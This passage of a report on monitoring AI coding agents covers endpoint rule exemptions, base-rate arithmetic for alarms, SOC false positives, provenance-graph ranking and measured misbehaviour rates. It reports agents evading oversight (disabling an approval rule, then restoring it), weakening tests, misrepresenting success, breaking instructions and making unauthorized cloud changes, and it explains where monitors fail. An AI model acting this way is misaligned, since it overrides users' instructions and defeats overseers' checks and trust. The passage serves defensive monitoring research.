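The agent can also be hard to identify. Many agents run inside general-purpose programs such as Python or Node.js, and exempting those would exempt a lot of other software. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this with "behavioral twins", pairs of programs that act identically except that one contacts an AI service and the other contacts an ordinary one. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every ordinary twin as an agent.

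Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks which service the program contacts, and it flagged none of the twins. The test covered only 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary workloads on one computer. The detector detected an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, so an exemption that relied on it would work only some of the time.

Elastic gives an example of what an exemption could hide. On 23 July 2026, a Claude Code session on a Mac sent a username and password to a temporary public web address and retrieved spending figures. It also made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and set macOS to keep that connection running after a restart. The user may have wanted to check a private dashboard from elsewhere, but the records could also fit something more serious. Elastic advises analysts not to close such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor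 started the activity. One of the rules that fired specifically detects AI tools setting up persistence, so the agent's identity was part of the reason for that alert.

Keeping every rule also causes problems. Sophos's rules repeatedly stopped Codex from downloading a legitimate installer, and a developer who loses enough time this way may try to turn the protection off. Analysts who see agents set off hundreds of harmless alerts may also start dismissing these alerts without reading them.

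A narrower exception can avoid some of this. For Sophos's four examples, a company might choose the following:

| Agent's action | Possible response | What would still raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading Python with a Windows tool | Allow it for Codex if the file comes from python.org and has a valid signature | The same tool downloading from an unknown site |
| Decrypting browser data | Keep blocking, and give the agent a separate browser with its own test accounts | Any attempt to read the user's saved logins |
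| Formatting PowerShell in an unusual way | Narrow the rule for everyone | Formatting that appears with other signs of disguise |
| Writing to the startup folder | Keep blocking until the user approves the exact file | Any file the user has not approved |

The exception for Python would still allow an agent to install it against the user's instructions, but it would hide much less than exempting everything Codex does. Administrators can also stop developers from running Claude Code with permission requests turned off, which The Hacker News recommends if that mode is causing the alarms.

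Fishbein suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted access. This keeps the user's saved passwords out of reach and makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's. But it can also hide the agent from security software on the main system. Canale and Soulis's detector missed agents running inside WSL 2, which runs Linux within Windows. A company that isolates its agents therefore also needs to collect logs from inside the container or virtual machine.

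## False alarms and base rates, from intrusion detection to agents

A company that leaves its endpoint rules on for coding agents will get false alarms. The share of alarms that are real depends on the rules and on how often its agents misbehave, which the company usually doesn't know. Researchers met the same problem in intrusion detection more than 25 years ago, and their arithmetic applies to agents almost unchanged.

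### Calculating precision

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N events, N × b are harmful, and a rule raises an alarm on a share d of them. That gives N × b × d true alarms. The remaining N × (1 − b) events are harmless and produce N × (1 − b) × f false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

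This is Bayes' rule. Dividing true alarms by false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

true alarms / false alarms = b / (1 − b) × d / f

Only the second fraction, d / f, depends on the rule. If a rule matches every session, as Falco's default rules did in the experiment with Claude Code, d and f are both 1. An alarm then provides no information, and the precision equals the share of harmful sessions in the data.

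Under the same formula, lowering the false positive rate can improve the ratio of true to false alarms far more than raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 50 to 100 percent doubles the ratio, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent multiplies it by a hundred.

### Axelsson's million records

Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies this to a hypothetical office with a few tens of Unix workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer. The computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records, so 20 of the million records come from intrusions.

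| False positive rate | Detection rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 20 | 1,000 | About 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 20 | 10 | About two-thirds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 14 | 10 | 58% |

Most alarms will be real only if the false positive rate is below 2 in 100,000 with perfect detection, or below 1.4 in 100,000 if the detector finds 70 percent of harmful records. Even if a detector wrongly flags only one harmless record in a thousand, 98 percent of its alarms in this example would be false. People tend to overlook the base rate when they guess such figures, which is the fallacy named in Axelsson's title.

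Even a precision of 50 percent may be too low. Nobody had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so Axelsson used research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would no longer trust a device if half its alarms were false.

Axelsson then compared the target with published tests of real detectors. A few came close, but several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

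When the detector in this example raises no alarm, it is almost always right. But this doesn't show that the detector works well, because 99.998 percent of records are harmless and a detector that never raised an alarm would be right that often too.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Axelsson took the figure of ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of attacks on SunOS, an old version of Unix, but guessed the number of intrusions. The calculation also treats every intrusion as equally hard to detect.

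### The same monitor at two base rates

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 95 percent of harmful agent sessions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Both rates are optimistic compared with those of the monitors that researchers have tested on agents so far. The table applies them to a million sessions.

| Base rate | Harmful sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 122 | 81,967 | 77,869 | 9,180 | 89% |
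| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The top row uses the share of the UK AI Security Institute's test runs that contained unsanctioned actions. The other two base rates are invented. About nine in ten of the monitor's alarms would be real on runs like the institute's. Fewer than one in a hundred would be real if a company used the same monitor on agents that misbehaved in one session out of 10,000.

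At the lowest base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 before half the alarms were real. The workload may matter more than the percentage of alarms that are real. With a 1% false positive rate, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would have about one harmful session and 100 false alarms. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each alarm, the false ones would take nearly 17 hours a day. That could be worth the time if the harmful session might destroy a customer database, but hardly if the session was likely to contain only a careless edit.

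### Counting by action or by session

A vendor may quote a false positive rate per action, while a company's analysts review whole sessions. The rate per session can be much higher. Suppose each harmless action has a 0.1 percent chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others. A session of 200 harmless actions then has a 0.999^200, or about 82 percent, chance of raising no alarms, so about 18 percent of such sessions raise at least one.

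In a session of 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 86 percent. Keeping that chance to 1 percent in a session of 200 actions would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 actions. All these figures are assumed or calculated from the assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that alarms are independent. Agents run the same commands repeatedly, and a build script that matches a rule once will probably match it every time. Some projects also involve far more suspicious-looking work than others. Both factors make alarms cluster in a few sessions.

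Clustering can greatly change how many sessions contain false alarms. A thousand sessions of 200 actions contain 200,000 actions, which produce 200 false alarms on average at a rate of 0.1 percent. If every alarm falls in a different session, 20 percent of the sessions are affected. If the alarms come in batches of 20, each in a different session, only 1 percent are. The company therefore has to count the affected sessions to know how many an analyst will have to read, because it can't work that out from the false positive rate per action alone.

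The unit of scoring also affects the detection rate. A harmful session of 200 actions may include one forbidden login and 199 harmless actions. If a monitor cannot detect forbidden logins but raises false alarms in 18 percent of harmless sessions, it will still flag about 18 percent of the sessions that contain a forbidden login. Scoring by session would count these as detections, even though harmless actions triggered the alarms.

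Axelsson acknowledged the problem of choosing a unit and fixed the size of an event at ten records. An agent session has no natural size, since it may last two minutes or two days.

### What "99% false positives" means

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied how staff at security operations centers, the teams that handle a company's alarms, judge what their tools report. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven centers (five in the UK, one in Bulgaria and one in India). Managers helped recruit the participants, so the sample was not random.

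The figure in the title is an estimate from one lead analyst, who said that 99 percent of the alarms at their center were false positives but that the team still had to look at them. One survey participant reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

The 99 percent is also a share of alarms, so it corresponds to a precision of 1 percent but gives little information about the false positive rate. In Axelsson's example, 98 percent of alarms were false even though the detector flagged only one harmless record in a thousand.

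Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99 percent to benign triggers. One interviewee described rules that detect outdated versions of Java. The rules work correctly, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so the rules set off many alarms. The same person had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack on databases, because the rule looked for those words. That rule was badly written, and a better one could have distinguished the product name from an attack.

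The difference may explain a disagreement in earlier research. A previous study reported that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem, yet 14 of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools frequently produced them. An analyst who counts only faulty alarms will give a much lower figure than one who counts every alarm that doesn't uncover an attack.

Analysts can recognize a benign trigger only if they know what is normal in the organization they monitor. One team investigated a surge of network traffic that came from a new security tool, which nobody had mentioned to them even though the network staff sat next to them. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks also described pressure to report anything suspicious, partly for fear of fines, which passes the false alarms on to the customer.

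Several of the Sophos examples were also benign triggers. What counts as normal for an agent depends on the user's request, which can change several times a day, much more often than the set of old Java versions a company runs.

### Linking alarms by cause

A monitor can join alarms from the same chain of events instead of judging each one alone. Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020) did this in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* with RapSheet, a program they added to Symantec's endpoint product.

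RapSheet first checks recorded events against rules for ATT&CK techniques. It then builds a provenance graph, as Trace2ATT&CK does, and marks each event that raised an alarm. Next it looks for alarms with no earlier alarm among their causes. It follows the graph forward from each of these and discards every branch without an alarm. Finally it arranges the remaining alarms by time. The result is a short history of related alarms, called a tactical provenance graph.

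To rank these graphs, RapSheet scores each alarm by doubling the technique's severity and adding its likelihood of success, both rated from 1 to 5. Most of the ratings come from a MITRE catalogue of attack patterns. A technique with medium severity and medium likelihood scores 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 out of a possible 15.

RapSheet then searches the graph for the longest series of alarms that follows the order in which ATT&CK lists its tactics, such as execution, persistence, discovery and lateral movement. The alarms need not be adjacent. It multiplies their scores, so a long series gets a very high total. If a graph contains discovery (6), execution (5), persistence (9), discovery (5) and lateral movement (10), in that order, RapSheet skips the first alarm because it comes too early, and the total is 5 × 9 × 5 × 10 = 2,250. An intruder can't lower the total by adding irrelevant steps, because RapSheet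 skips them.

Hassan and colleagues collected a week of data from 34 computers that a product development team at Symantec used for its normal work. They also staged five attacks, including some that imitated the hacking groups APT29 and APT3.

| Stage | Total | From the staged attacks | Share from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate alarms | 58,096 | 1,104 | 1.9% |
| Linked graphs | 681 | 5 | 0.7% |
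| Graphs above the threshold | About 20 | 5 | About 25% |

Linking reduced the number of items to review by a factor of 85, but it did not make a randomly chosen item more likely to be a real attack. Ranking the graphs improved those odds. With the threshold set low enough to keep all five attacks, RapSheet removed 97.8 percent of the false graphs. An analyst working down the ranking would have found the attacks in 2nd, 5th, 10th, 15th and 16th place.

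These are good results for a single week, but the base rate was artificially high. About 15 harmless graphs remained above the threshold. If the same 34 computers were attacked once a year and every week produced that many harmless graphs, the analyst would see about 780 of them for each real one. The researchers also chose the threshold knowing which graphs were attacks, whereas a company would have to set it without knowing.

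Tracing causes can be harder than these results suggest. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026) point out that most academic work uses detailed logs from Linux and similar systems. Windows produces much noisier graphs, and the condensed records kept by commercial endpoint products complicate tracing further. Hassan and colleagues ran into part of this problem. They had to collect an extra kind of message, which Windows programs use to request services from one another, because the graphs broke into disconnected pieces without it.

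### An agent's work as one long chain

RapSheet relies on harmless alarms being scattered while an intruder's alarms form an orderly chain. A coding agent's harmless alarms also form a chain, since nearly everything it does descends from one process. The first alarm in a session would usually become the starting point of a graph, and most later alarms would join it.

The ranking could then put obedient agents above disobedient ones. In the invented sessions below, a rule fires whenever the agent starts a shell, and every alarm scores 9.

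| Session | Alarms, in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets up a test server, as asked | Execution, persistence, discovery, lateral movement, exfiltration | 59,049 |
| The agent reads a password file that its instructions put off limits | Execution, credential access | 81 |
| The agent weakens a test so that it passes | Execution | 9 |

The agent in the top row starts a shell, installs a service that runs at startup, looks up the network's machines, logs in to one over SSH and uploads the results. All of this is ordinary administration. Longer sessions are also more prone to false matches, because more alarms mean more chances to find five in the right order.

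The 2020 data contain hints of both problems, although the activity came from people rather than agents. The highest-ranked graph was harmless. It recorded an employee compressing sensitive files on several computers and moving them to the company's external storage site, and these actions matched seven tactics in order. Another harmless graph, ranked fourth, contained 52,403 alarms, 92 percent of all false alarms. Agents that compile software and move files all day could produce many graphs like these.

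The order of tactics helps detect intruders because each stage tends to depend on an earlier one. Hassan and colleagues note that an intruder usually has to gain higher privileges before opening protected credential files. An agent may have the access it needs from the start, so its misbehavior can be a single action with no earlier stages.

Some misbehavior does follow the order of an attack. RapSheet would probably have ranked the break-in at Hugging Face highly, but it would probably have ranked an authorized hacking exercise highly too.

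Grouping alarms is more promising than ranking them. An analyst who received one graph for an agent's session, instead of 300 separate alarms, could compare the whole session with its task. Starting a new graph with each prompt, using prompt numbers like AgentLoupe's, would help by dividing a long day's work into separate jobs, each with an instruction to check it against.

The score would have to depend on something other than the order of tactics, such as whether a graph reaches a file, account or machine outside the scope of the task. In the table above, the forbidden password file would then rank first and the test server last. This ranking would still miss the weakened test, because the agent was allowed to edit that file.

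A fair trial of such a system would mix a few planted violations into several weeks of ordinary agent sessions and report how far down the ranking an analyst had to read to find each one. Staged attacks alone would not be enough to judge the system.

### When a person or a second model checks the alarm

Most companies don't act on an alarm until a person has looked at it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated an actual problem, and why. The employees were right in 83 percent of cases but could rarely give a correct justification.

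Twelve people is a small sample, but 83 percent accuracy would still leave many errors at a low base rate. Suppose an analyst receives 100 alarms, one of them real, and judges both real and harmless alarms correctly 83 percent of the time. The analyst will pass on about 17 harmless alarms and has an 83 percent chance of passing on the real one, so only about 5 percent of the alarms passed on will be real. This is only an illustration, because the study's overall figure does not show whether accuracy was the same for both kinds.

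The missing justifications could be a bigger problem with agents than with intruders. An analyst may correctly sense that something is wrong with a session without knowing whether the user, an outsider or the agent was responsible, and the company needs to know which it was in order to respond.

A second automated check is cheaper. For the monitor with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false positive rate, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a session that raises an alarm has a 0.9 percent chance of being harmful. If a second monitor with the same rates also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance rises to 47 percent. But requiring both alarms lowers the detection rate to 90 percent.

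Independence is again the weak point, because two language models that read the same transcript may both believe the same false statement in it. For example, a second model reading Mythos 5's reasoning might well have missed the attack that Anthropic's monitors missed. A check of the system log against a list of permitted destinations would be less likely to make the same mistake.

A second check can remove many of the episodes that a first pass flags. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for misalignment, which they defined as a breakdown that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The first pass flagged 29,896 episodes. A second pass by the same model, with different instructions, kept 16,118 of them, or 53.9 percent.

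Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent genuine. If the second pass discarded no genuine episodes, the first pass had a precision of about 50 percent, even though problems were common in these sessions and the model had instructions to be cautious.

The researchers found two recurring kinds of mistake in the first pass. Sometimes the model flagged behavior that the developer had shown no sign of minding. Other times it marked the agent at fault because it could not see a file or tool result that the log left out. The first kind is close to a benign trigger, since the agent may really have departed from normal practice without the developer minding.

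### How often agents misbehave in ordinary use

No published study reports how often agents doing ordinary work steal credentials, enter systems without permission or take data, the kinds of misbehavior ATT&CK rules are best suited to detect. The rate of 1 in 10,000 used above could be far too high or too low.

The nearest figures come from studies of coding sessions. Zhang reported rates of 1.9 percent for severe monitor evasion and 1.8 percent for severe misrepresented success in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or consequential, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. At a base rate of 1.9 percent, the monitor with the assumed rates would have a precision of about 65 percent.

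That calculation suits a monitor that reads transcripts. In one of Zhang's examples, the agent switched off a rule requiring another person's approval, merged its own code and then switched the rule back on. It used access it already had, so an endpoint detection rule on the developer's computer would have little to match.

The rate also depends heavily on who is in the sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules that the agents could break. If that user contributed only a small share of the sessions, the rate for everyone else would be about 1 percent. Many other sessions had no review process, so their agents had nothing to evade. A company with strict rules may therefore measure more misbehavior than one with none, even if its agents behave the same.

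A language model judged these sessions, and a second model challenged every case the first rated severe. Zhang also found lies by omission harder to detect than active misbehavior, so the true rate of misrepresented success could be higher.

Tang and colleagues report a much larger number for a much broader category. Their 16,118 episodes amount to about 78 for every 100 sessions, although one session can contain several. The most common problem, in 38 percent of episodes, was the agent breaking an explicit instruction from the developer. Some of these cases were serious, including unauthorized changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. Others were trivial, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to.

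In 90.5 percent of the episodes, the harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage. Few security teams would want an alarm for each one. The count also leaves out every failure that the developer either didn't notice or corrected without comment, so it excludes false reports that the developer believed.

Both studies used sessions from SWE-chat, so they are not independent. Both also rely heavily on developers who made their sessions public, which people who work on confidential code are less likely to do.

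Other published figures have the wrong denominator. Gray Swan's cheating rates come from scenarios it built to test agents, and Intezer counted alerts instead of sessions. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four severe break-ins, all from hacking tests. If that were the true rate, a monitor with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise more than a million false alarms for each real case. But the search may have missed some break-ins, and less severe violations are presumably more common.

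A company can estimate its base rate by having people read a random sample of sessions, including ones that raised no alarm. If reviewers find no violations in n sessions, the rate is below about 3 / n with 95 percent confidence. Three hundred clean sessions would put it below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean sessions, which is more than most companies could read by hand. The company also has to sample each kind of work separately, because an agent that manages servers and one that edits spreadsheets are unlikely to misbehave equally often.
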